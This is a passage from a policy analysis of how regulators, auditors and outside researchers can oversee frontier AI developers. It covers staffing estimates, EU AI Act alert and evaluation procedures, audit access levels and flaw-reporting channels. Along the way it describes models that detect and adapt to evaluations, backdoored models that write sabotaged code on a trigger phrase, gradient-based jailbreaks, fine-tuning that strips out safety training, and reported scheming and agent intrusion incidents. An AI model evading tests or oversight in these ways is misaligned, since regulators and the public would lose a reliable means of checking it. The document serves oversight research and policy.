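| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | On demand |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | On demand |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | If they suspect a problem |
| Securities | 30 | Under 30 | Limited |
| Telecommunications devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | Limited |
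| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 | If they suspect a problem |

These figures are rough, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. The nuclear estimate multiplies 40 real people by between 31 and 50. Revenue is also an odd measure of how much there is to inspect, because a regulator doesn't need twice as many testers when the same few companies sell twice as much of the same few models. Estimating the work directly gives the total some support, though. Stein and colleagues think a single threat could need up to a dozen auditors, so examining four threats at each of six developers at once would occupy up to 288 people.

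The access column is more informative than the staff numbers, because access on demand makes police patrols possible, while access only on suspicion is closer to fire-alarm oversight. The three regimes that Stein and colleagues rank highest on criticality and market concentration all give officials access on demand.

### Inspection arrangements for frontier developers

The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, comes closest to the public tester that Stein and colleagues describe. The government pays for its tests, and government staff, not the company, judge the evidence. But in 2024 Stein and colleagues described such institutes as doing one-off audits without continuous access, and companies' commitments to them as voluntary. Under those terms, a company can limit what the staff examine.

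Embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside a developer, would have the continuous access that one-off tests lack. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to accept them, though either company could change its mind. These evaluators could learn that a training run had gone wrong without waiting for an incident report, and could examine models that the company uses only internally. Their independence depends on who appoints them, who pays them and whether they may publish their findings. Stein and colleagues warn that auditors chosen by the company they audit tend to be lenient because they want to be chosen again.

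In SB 315, Illinois lawmakers required annual independent audits starting in 2028, so there are no results yet. Yearly audits suit things that change slowly, such as company procedures and security systems, better than they suit models, because a developer may release several models between audits.

The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 also includes an auditor, but the accord is voluntary. An auditor without legal powers can ask for a document but can't make the company hand it over. She can report the refusal, which may embarrass the company if the public ever sees the report.

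### Cost, dependence and small samples

If inspection took 300 specialists at $300,000 each, they would cost $90 million a year, before the cost of computing and of the developers' own time. Disagreement about whether that is too much is mostly disagreement about risk. Someone who sees a 1-in-200 chance each year of an AI disaster costing $100 billion expects to lose an average of $500 million a year, and should pay for the inspectors if they cut the chance by about a fifth. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 should not, because the expected loss is only $10 million a year. Stein and colleagues suggest funding the work with a mix of public money and industry fees.

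Inspectors also depend on the company they inspect, which holds the model and the records and employs the engineers who know the system best. In the nuclear industry, operators help collect evidence about their own cybersecurity, but officials judge it. Stein and colleagues envision a similar team for AI, made up of officials, appointed experts and senior people from the developer, and they want its access guaranteed by law. This dependence may shrink with practice. In aviation and the life sciences, continued access taught public bodies enough to write more standardized guidelines, and over time private auditors could take over some of the work. Companies don't always share what they know, however. Stein and colleagues cite the oil companies' research on climate change and the financial auditors who withheld what they knew about Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding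 its debts.

Hiring experts raises the problem of reputation again. Governments will often have to recruit people who understand frontier models from developers, and many will expect to return. Leaver uses her model to warn about such officials, and she recommends appointing fewer mid-career professionals who care strongly about their standing with peers and future employers. An AI regulator can hardly follow that advice, because it needs their skills, but it could follow her other recommendation and give them long contracts.

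A regulator could visit every AI firm if, as Stein and colleagues assume for their calculations, six firms share the market. Small samples are therefore less of a problem for an AI inspector than for someone who checks 50 of an agency's 1,000 decisions. A model's behavior is much harder to sample. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, an inspector who tries 1,000 tasks will miss it about nine times in ten. She would need to try about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Software can run that many tests, but no number of tests will reveal behavior that appears only in circumstances they never create.

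### Companies and models that adapt to the test

Inspection could also fail because what is being inspected changes in response. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, argues that AI tests belong to the industry they are supposed to judge, and that the same competition shapes both. The paper builds on the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that once people know how they are being measured, they work to improve the measurement and not the thing it stands for. Its example of a company doing this on purpose is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognized an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over.

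An AI developer could do the same, but Gasser and colleagues worry more that a model can adapt to test conditions without anyone instructing it to. They cite evidence that frontier models can detect that they are being evaluated and what the evaluation is for. Carelessness also spoils tests. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 that material from several standard benchmarks had slipped into the training data, so a high score might show only that the model had been trained on the questions.

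A developer can't train a model on questions that a government tester has kept secret, so Gasser and colleagues go too far when they claim that nothing prevents a model from adapting to an evaluation. But secrecy only delays adaptation, and may not delay it for long. Once the tester explains why a model failed, the developer can train the next one to pass, perhaps without making it safer in any other way. Secret questions also don't help if the model can detect from their style that it is being tested.

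Gasser and colleagues would keep inspection but change how inspectors work. Every major evaluation framework would expire unless someone showed that it still measured what it was meant to. Several evaluators with different incentives would examine the same systems and report safety, robustness and fairness separately rather than as one score. Regulators would also keep monitoring models after release, which would show whether the earlier tests had predicted anything. A 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Gasser and colleagues summarize, found that far more resources still go to testing before release than to monitoring afterwards. Gasser and colleagues concede that existing institutions can't yet work this way.

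Their argument is also mainly about tests, but an inspector can do more than test. She can compare a model's answers in an evaluation with logs of its ordinary work, much as a regulator could have compared a Volkswagen's performance in the laboratory with the same car's on the road. She can also ask the engineers what they trained the model to do. A developer can falsify logs and coach engineers, but it then has to keep several accounts consistent. NASA's Hubble telescope reached orbit in 1990 with a misshapen mirror because the instruments used to check it on the ground were badly calibrated and nobody had made an effective independent check.

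## The case for letting alarms direct inspections

An inspector who is allowed to read any log and question any engineer still has to decide where to start. A small inspectorate can use alarms to choose, investigating when someone reports a problem. Without inspections, the regulator would often have no way to tell a true report from a mistaken or malicious one.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposed an arrangement of this kind, with hiring software and facial recognition in mind rather than frontier models. Outsiders would submit complaints about algorithms to a national incident reporting system, and regulators would use the complaints to choose priority targets. Regulators could then encourage independent auditors to examine repeatedly flagged systems, for example by offering contracts or rewards for finding faults.

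### Evidence from other industries

The US Food and Drug Administration already relies partly on alarms. It collects reports of harm from drugs and medical devices, and re-examines products that attract repeated complaints. In the regimes that Raji and colleagues survey, public inspectors are short of staff, so they more often start from a complaint or an estimate of risk than inspect everyone.

Complaints seem to help inspectors decide where to look. One analysis of American nursing homes found that complaints predicted how homes performed at later inspections, and another study found that reports to a vaccine database predicted real safety problems. But residents and their families see a nursing home from the inside every day, while hardly anyone outside a frontier developer can see inside it. Inspectors also visit every nursing home whether or not anyone complains, and without those visits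 researchers would have had much less to compare the complaints with.

An alarm can also improve an existing inspection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring whether accuracy differed between demographic groups. It missed that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men, until an outside audit, Gender Shades, drew attention to such differences.

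After an alarm identifies a target, someone has to choose the inspector. Raji and colleagues want a regulator or an accreditation body to choose, or at least a central fund to pay the inspector, and they have good evidence for this. In a two-year randomized trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them than when the audited firm did. Car owners who can choose their own inspectors pick lenient ones. In every regime in the survey where the audited company chooses and pays an independent auditor, the auditor must be accredited, which sets a minimum standard but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Raji and colleagues would add an oversight board, like the one Congress created for financial auditors after Enron, to discipline auditors and set the scope of their work.

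The regulator, not the company, should also arrange the inspector's access. A study of factory-style monitoring done by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found that the firm's audits missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand.

### How the European Union joins the two

Articles 89 to 93 of the EU's AI Act apply the same idea to general-purpose models. Article 89 lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, monitor developers on its own initiative. It also gives "downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model, a right to complain that the developer has broken the rules. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks complainants for their names and evidence and promises to handle complaints confidentially, but sets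 no date for a decision.

Article 90 creates a more expert alarm by letting a scientific panel of 60 independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an unofficial copy of the panel's rules, at least a simple majority of the members must agree to an alert. That is 31 members if all 60 seats are filled.

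Suppose a developer releases a model in Europe, and two university groups publish evidence that it sometimes hides malicious code in the software it writes. A member of the panel reads their papers and wants to see the developer's own tests. Under Article 91, the panel has to ask the Commission to demand them, and the rules that Springlex reproduces require a third of the panel's members to authorize the request. The AI Office then has two weeks to process it, starting once the panel has supplied any further details the office wants. The office may refuse if it gives reasons. If it agrees, the Commission sends the developer a letter that sets a deadline.

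The panel reads the answer and then votes, with no deadline, on whether to issue an alert. To issue one, it needs reason to suspect that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the Act's conditions for classifying a model as posing a systemic risk. The alert must include a contact at the developer, the facts and the panel's reasons.

After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers once it has informed the AI Board, on which the member states sit. Article 90 does not require it to act, or to reply by any date.

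If the Commission decides to act, it can request more documents or evaluate the model. Article 92 lets the AI Office do an evaluation, after consulting the Board, either when documents don't settle whether the developer has complied or to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert about one. The Commission decides what access it needs and by when. The developer can ask for more time to provide that access, and the evaluation itself has no deadline. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access can include the model's weights and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the testers' work, which makes it harder for the developer to train its next model on their questions.

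The Commission may hire independent experts for the evaluation, and may appoint them directly from the panel. A scientist who voted for the alert could therefore end up testing whether it was right. The regulation requires the Commission to check experts' ties to AI companies but doesn't cover this conflict. The Commission could avoid it by choosing someone else.

If the evaluators find the malicious code and this raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request mitigation. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may talk to the developer first, and if the developer offers promises, the Commission can make them binding instead of restricting the model. Article 93 sets no time limit either. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine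 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, but the Commission must first give it at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings.

So the law fixes the length of only one step before the restriction, the two weeks for handling the panel's request. Suppose the developer takes three weeks to answer, the panel one week to vote, the Commission one to decide, the developer two to open access, the evaluators six to test, and the two sides four to talk. Including the two weeks fixed by law, the restriction would come 19 weeks after the panel first asked for information.

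The July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be a risk of serious damage and evidence that, on its face, shows a breach of the Act. An alert about a danger is not enough by itself, although a developer that has left a systemic risk unmitigated has probably also broken the Act.

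### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's powers over these developers began on August 2, 2026. The Commission prefers to start with informal discussions and use formal powers when those are not sufficient, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information that month, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, which is probably too late, since Borak (2026) reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

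Some of these requests were police-patrol oversight. The Commission asked more than 30 companies for summaries of their training data because they had neither published them nor joined the informal discussions, and there is no report that a complaint prompted the requests. The Commission also asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Those questions followed several widely reported hacking incidents, so alarms may have prompted them.

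It is less clear how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding, and under Article 91 a developer "shall supply" the information. But Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and the Act's separate rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, don't require companies to answer a simple request. A model developer that ignored a request because of its title would be taking a considerable legal risk.

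The clearest case of alarms directing the Commission's attention came later. In July, Euronext quoted officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their models' attacks on other companies before the public knew. On November 6, about 14 weeks later, the Commission asked both developers how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

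The scientific panel has apparently been involved only as an adviser. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen convened the panel on October 9 and that the AI Office, on the panel's advice, questioned the two companies. The reported questions cover the same subjects as those in August, so they may not have been new.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which follows the Act's enforcement closely, mentions no qualified alert or model evaluation as of November 24. The panel could have sent an alert privately, since neither Article 90 nor the panel's procedure for alerts requires publication. The newsletter describes an open letter asking the European Council to ensure full enforcement, with the information requests followed by steps ranging from evaluations to market removal and fines. That suggests the signatories didn't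 think the Commission had reached those steps.

A legal dispute may keep the Commission from acting. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that specialists doubt whether the Act covers incidents during pre-release testing. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico concedes that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they do once a model breaks out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. If the specialists are right, even a true and timely alert about such a model might not lead to an evaluation.

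### Looking where nobody has complained

An inspectorate that acts only on alarms will miss whatever the alarms miss. If an AI agent steals a hospital's records, the hospital can't use the European channel for downstream providers unless it also builds systems on the agent's underlying model, and the Commission's general complaints tool doesn't cover breaches of the rules for model developers. Insiders have a separate whistleblower channel. The panel's members know more than most complainants, but they still depend on published evidence, tips and whatever the Commission obtains for them. If a developer keeps a dangerous model to itself and its staff stay silent, none of these channels will produce an alarm.

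Even among people who can complain, some do so less often than others. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that residents of poor and minority neighborhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets, although studies of complaints about American financial companies have found bias in both directions. Alarms can also waste inspectors' time. In one study of restaurants, inspectors spent so much effort checking whether posted compliance notices were accurate that they had less left for unsafe food.

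If inspectors come only when someone complains, a developer can also avoid inspection without reducing hazards, by discouraging its staff from speaking up and outsiders from testing its models.

Supporters of letting alarms direct inspections can reply that the regulator should reserve some inspections for projects that nobody has complained about. The AI Act allows this, since the AI Office can monitor developers unprompted and Article 92 doesn't limit evaluations to cases with an alert. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to reserve any evaluations for such projects.

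To see what such a reserve could achieve, suppose a regulator oversees 90 projects and can make ten inspections a year. Ten of the projects have drawn an alarm. The most credible alarm has a 95% chance of being true, the next 85%, and so on down to 5%. The regulator follows up the most credible alarms first. Eight of the other 80 projects have a serious unreported problem. The regulator chooses projects for random inspection only from those 80, and any inspection finds a problem if there is one.

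| Alarm-led inspections | Random inspections | Reported problems confirmed, on average | Unreported problems found, on average | Chance of finding any unreported problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 2 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.75 | 0.5 | 42% |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 67% |

Moving two inspections from alarms to random checks doesn't change the expected number of problems found, because the two weakest alarms were probably false. Moving five finds 1.25 fewer reported problems on average and only 0.5 more unreported ones, so it beats following alarms alone only if an unreported problem does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a reported one. If it does three times as much, the best split is seven inspections for alarms and three at random. A random inspection's 10% chance of finding an unreported problem is then worth as much as a 30% chance of confirming a reported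 one, which is better than following the alarms with a 25%, 15% or 5% chance of being true, but worse than following the one at 35%.

These figures overstate the value of random inspections, because an inspector who has a complaint to follow up knows what to look for. If she found only half of the problems nobody had reported, two random inspections would find 0.1 problems a year instead of 0.2.

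Random inspections also help the regulator estimate how common unreported problems are, which no number of alarm-led inspections can do. But if ten random inspections all found nothing, the regulator could be 95% confident only that the rate of such problems was below about 26%.

There are few enough frontier developers that a regulator could visit them all and choose at random which models, logs and dates to check. Surprise matters because conditions can improve during an inspection. A study cited by Raji and colleagues found that patients at 205 English hospitals noticed cleaner wards during inspection periods. Another study found that unannounced visits to nursing homes gave better information about care, while announced ones might be better for finding organizational problems. An AI regulator could similarly announce its reviews of a developer's procedures but sample the logs without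 warning.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that existing mechanisms for intermittent oversight don't give regulators the right tools to supervise AI agents or intervene when necessary. An attack like the one on Hugging Face can be over before an inspector arrives, whether a complaint or a random draw prompted the inspection. The inspector then has to rely on what the developer recorded.

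## What outside researchers and users can detect

Fire-alarm oversight works only if someone notices a problem. What people outside a developer can notice depends on how much access they have to the model and the company's records.

### Four levels of access

Users of a public AI product see how it behaves toward them, so they may notice dangerous medical advice or an agent that deletes files it was supposed to keep. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) mentions an artist who tested the image generator Midjourney and found a "visual plagiarism problem". But chatbot users, unlike readers of a social network, can't see what the product shows other people, so a user who gets a bad answer can't tell whether it is a fluke or is happening to thousands of others.

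Researchers can measure how often a model fails by using their own software to send it questions through its programming interface (API). In 2023, researchers found that asking OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to repeat a word over and over could make it print personal information from its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an audit because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. Some models can now recognize when they are being tested, so the paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice is too strong.

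Outside researchers and users can prove that a model has a failure by querying it, but they can't prove that it has none. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Suppose someone has tampered with a model's training so that it writes sabotaged code whenever a request contains a certain five-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^20 possible phrases, and a researcher who tried a million a second would need about three million years to test every one.

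Testers who can see a model's internal workings can calculate how changing each part of a prompt would move the model toward a forbidden answer, then improve the prompt step by step. The result often looks like gibberish, so a person guessing at prompts would almost never find it. According to Casper and colleagues, some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. Researchers developed them on an openly available model and found that they also worked on the closed ones. Testers with this access can also fine-tune a model (train it further) on a few harmful examples. This can reveal a dangerous ability that safety training has suppressed but not removed, and that a tester who saw only refusals would miss.

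Internal access can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might pander to its users' politics. A researcher limited to queries can only look for pandering in the model's answers. A researcher with internal access can also test whether a classifier can tell from the model's internal state if a user has said they are conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model is unlikely to be treating the two groups differently. But the tools for this are imperfect, and when Casper and colleagues wrote, researchers had thoroughly explained only how networks perform simple tasks.

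Training records and company documents reveal things that are hard to learn from the model itself. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor can use internal test results to see what the developer has already tested, and other documents may show whether managers knew about a danger before they released a model. But these records don't show how the finished model behaves, and they omit anything the company never wrote down.

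mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a reply to Casper and colleagues by someone who audits algorithms for a living, argues that auditors don't need to look inside. On this view, an audit should establish whether a system is harming people, and the engineers can work out why. An auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a reason to look for fixable ones. The blog's author prefers to examine all the available historical data on how a system treated real people.

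Auditing past outcomes works well for a hospital algorithm that has already sorted thousands of patients, because a bias against Black patients will show up in the records. An outsider with only query access wouldn't have those records, however. This kind of audit works badly for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because the audit is supposed to prevent the first case.

### What turns researchers into sentinels

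A researcher who could find a flaw still needs permission to look for it, protection from lawsuits and account bans, somewhere to report it, and someone who is required to respond.

In 2024, leading developers' terms of service prohibited most of the tests that matter for safety. A researcher who asked a model for bomb-making instructions, to check that it would refuse, broke the same rules as someone who planned to build a bomb. The company could close her account without explanation or take her to court. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had reported plagiarism. Researchers seem to have feared lawsuits more often than they faced them, though OpenAI argued in its copyright dispute with the *New York Times* that the newspaper's research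 into its model amounted to hacking.

Much of this evidence comes from informal discussions that Longpre and colleagues had with each other and with people they work with. They acknowledge that the sample leaves out researchers who were too worried to start. Those who did go ahead sometimes chose safer subjects, such as a model's text instead of its images or use of tools. If that is typical, fear of reprisal keeps researchers from raising some of the most useful alarms.

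Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments. One was a legal safe harbor, in which a company would promise not to sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed its disclosure policy. Researchers would have to test only permitted systems, avoid harming users or invading their privacy, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Someone other than the company would have to be able to judge good faith, whereas Meta and Anthropic at the time reserved that judgment to themselves. A company's promise can't protect a researcher from criminal charges, so Longpre and colleagues also wanted governments to provide guidance and, where appropriate, their own safe harbors.

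A technical safe harbor would protect the researcher's account. This is harder to arrange because a researcher testing whether a model will help with weapons sends the same prompts as someone who wants a weapon. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, give them traceable access keys, and answer for any misuse. As an alternative, they suggest that companies could run an open appeals process and restore accounts they had suspended by mistake. Bommasani and colleagues note that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting a safe harbor.

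These protections don't specify where researchers should send their findings. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* describes a 2025 proposal by Longpre and more than 30 others, including some who found the GPT-3.5 flaw. Longpre called the current situation "a little bit of the Wild West". According to MIT News's summary of the proposal, researchers would report flaws in a standard format, large developers would provide the infrastructure to receive the reports, and a shared system would pass information about flaws between developers.

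The shared system matters because a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around one model's safeguards, often works on other companies' models too. Other businesses may also need warning. If an image model readily produces synthetic child-abuse pictures, Bommasani and colleagues want the companies that build applications on it to be told, along with the suppliers of its training data, who may be holding real ones.

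### What developers have adopted

Before Longpre and colleagues published their 2024 paper, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". It left some doubt about what those terms covered.

Two years later, researchers still had few places to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report one. Both companies pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a researcher must first be accepted into the program and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability-reporting programs they had.

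Anthropic runs a more open program for cyberattack jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model than for weapons jailbreaks. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model, days after its launch, because of an alleged jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains the difference between the two programs. Secrecy is easier to justify when a published prompt could help someone make a biological weapon. It is much harder to justify for flaws that Anthropic has already fixed, but the weapons program also bars researchers from disclosing those without Anthropic's consent.

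A reporting channel is of little use if nobody reads the reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He included partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated response. Google lets users mark an answer as unsafe, but its system doesn't acknowledge the report or let users explain how they got the answer.

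Developers may have a legal reason to stay silent about a flaw, because acknowledging it could help victims prove negligence if someone later uses it to cause harm. A law requiring developers to acknowledge and assess each serious report by a deadline would remove the advantage of ignoring it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a less strict alternative, an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies, and let researchers publish after a limited delay. Computer security has had such a coordinator, CERT/CC, since 1988. Both have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

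Part of the shared system now exists in FLARE-AI, a website that prepares a single report for all the developers, coordinators and databases that a flaw concerns. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) introduced it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They estimate that without it, a researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms for a dozen organizations. FLARE-AI requires only six fields and offers up to 30. But at its launch in July 2026 it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organizations, and it cannot make any of them respond.

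### Secrets, dangerous capabilities and vetted access

Developers can reasonably object that giving auditors access creates risks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that, leaving aside the resources required, stronger access brings an auditor closer to rebuilding the system from scratch. A rival could use the same information to copy trade secrets, and a criminal could use a stolen model without its safeguards. Fine-tuning access is a particular worry because a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training.

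The usual proposal is to give more access to fewer people, under tighter control. Anyone could query a public model. Vetted researchers could run deeper tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model's parameters, or could develop tests on a mock version for the developer to run on the real one. A few inspectors could see everything in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 experts to inspect nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues think that such measures, backed by confidentiality agreements and legal penalties, could make auditors about as safe as employees. Employees may even pose the greater risk to trade secrets, because developers regularly hire one another's staff.

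This answer is stronger for the secure room than for the special interface. Casper and colleagues concede that some calculations could let a tester reconstruct parameters she wasn't allowed to download, and that nobody yet knows how to make an interface both fully flexible and fully secure. They suggest letting developers challenge a particular request and have someone adjudicate the dispute.

If the developer decides which researchers get vetted, it can favor people with connections to it. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's programs. Even if outside institutions do the vetting, a company could choose only a few of them and leave out its critics.

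The nearest working legal model is the European Union's Digital Services Act, under which a public authority decides which researchers get access to platform data. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator that enforces the Act. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU or what platforms do about them.

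The coordinator in the country where the platform is established, which for many of the largest platforms is Ireland, decides whether to approve the project. If it does, it requires the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, including trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request, and the coordinator decides whether to accept it.

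This route opened only in October 2025, so most of the early evidence concerns a simpler right in the same article, which lets researchers study public data. Platforms made even that difficult. The same month, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had imposed burdensome procedures on researchers. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. AI developers would probably resist at least as hard over data that isn't public.

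Raji and colleagues criticized the Act in 2022 for limiting this kind of access to academics. The final text also admits nonprofit research institutes, but a journalist or an ordinary user with a worrying discovery still can't apply. The Act provides data but not permission to attack a system to test whether it fails, and a version for frontier AI would need to provide both. The EU's AI Act lets Commission-appointed experts examine a model, but it has no similar procedure for researchers with their own questions.

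### Watching without the developer's help

Journalists and arms-control monitors already use open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) ask whether it could also reveal an AI system operating outside human control. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 14 specialists and rated 12 potential signals of such a system.

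| Signal | How feasible it is to monitor | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, shared by users, of manipulative or disobedient behavior | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Public code repositories, including leaked access keys | High | Medium |
| Databases of AI incidents | High | Medium |
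| Network traffic to the companies that run models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that conceal what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Suppliers' security practices | Medium | Medium |
| Statistical quirks, such as an agent's usual cloud provider | Medium | Medium |
| Odd chains of decisions, such as unexpected independent action | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low |
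| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on new servers | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |

Researchers have already used the first of these signals on a large scale. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people had posted. It identified 698 credible incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that were related to scheming, which roughly means that a system appeared to pursue its own ends covertly. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period, though some of the rise could reflect wider use of AI agents or people sharing the agents' mistakes more often. About one transcript in 260 contained an incident, but that isn't the rate in ordinary use, because people are more likely to post strange conversations than dull ones.

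The second signal, an agent doing far more than its user asked, may produce many false alarms, since harmless coding agents can do this too. Bollinger and colleagues report that their interviewees consistently endorsed the signal, but nobody had tested it against a confirmed loss of control. Bollinger and colleagues knew of no such case when their paper appeared in June 2026.

Bollinger and colleagues recommend starting with user transcripts, unexpected connections between computers, and systems that conceal what they are doing. They say outsiders can monitor all three without help from leading AI developers or national security agencies. This claim is convincing for transcripts but less so for connections, which they rate in their own table as hard to monitor without a regulator's access. They are most confident in watching traffic to the few cloud providers that run frontier models, because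 an agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of them each time it reasons. But the cloud providers are the ones who can see most of that traffic, and an agent that runs a model on a local computer wouldn't produce any.

Proponents of monitoring public information for signs of a loss of control over AI accept that it can't reveal one in real time or with high confidence, and that many of the most useful pieces of evidence are in developers' private logs. They expect outsiders to spot anomalies and build the case for a regulator to demand those logs. Public evidence may also become scarcer as more agents run locally, which is one reason they want monitoring to begin now.

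Bollinger and colleagues consider sustained funding from outside the industry the most useful structural change. They argue that developers and governments may have too little incentive to watch every company's models and share what they find. Monitors also need to follow systems over time, because a system that drifts gradually beyond its instructions may look normal on any one day, and short grants don't suit that work. They would start with philanthropic money. A compulsory levy on developers, paid into a common pool like the one in the trial with environmental auditors, might also protect monitors' independence. Because that money would still come from the industry, lawmakers would have to make sure that the companies had no say in who received it.

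## Hazards that no outsider can observe, and who noticed the incidents of 2026

An AI developer can create a serious hazard that users, researchers and monitors of public records cannot detect. For example, it might learn during training that a new model can help design a pathogen, or it might let agents run its internal software with weak controls. Only a handful of employees could notice some hazards in time, and for others there may be no one who could.

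### Six hazards, from easiest to hardest to notice

The table ranks six hazards by who could notice each one before it did serious harm. The ranking is a judgment about what each group can observe, and individual cases will differ.

| Hazard | Who could notice in time | What they would see |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to users | Anyone who uses the model | The answer itself |
| Intrusions into other firms' systems | The affected firm | Unusual activity on its network |
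| Risky internal deployment | The developer's staff only | Logs, permissions, missing safeguards |
| Dangerous capabilities found in training | A few staff, or only inspectors with deep access | Test results, or what the model can do after further training |
| Models that behave differently when tested | Inspectors with deep access, or perhaps nobody | A mismatch between tests and ordinary work |
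| Stolen model weights | Perhaps nobody | Possibly a large transfer of data |

Users are likely to report harmful answers only when the answers harm them. Someone who asked for weapon instructions and got them won't complain, so the developer's logs may be the only record.

A company knows its own network better than any outsider does and has strong reasons to watch it. If an AI agent breaks in, the company may detect the intrusion but be unable to tell whose agent it was. It may also miss the intrusion, because an agent that logs in with a real password looks much like the password's owner.

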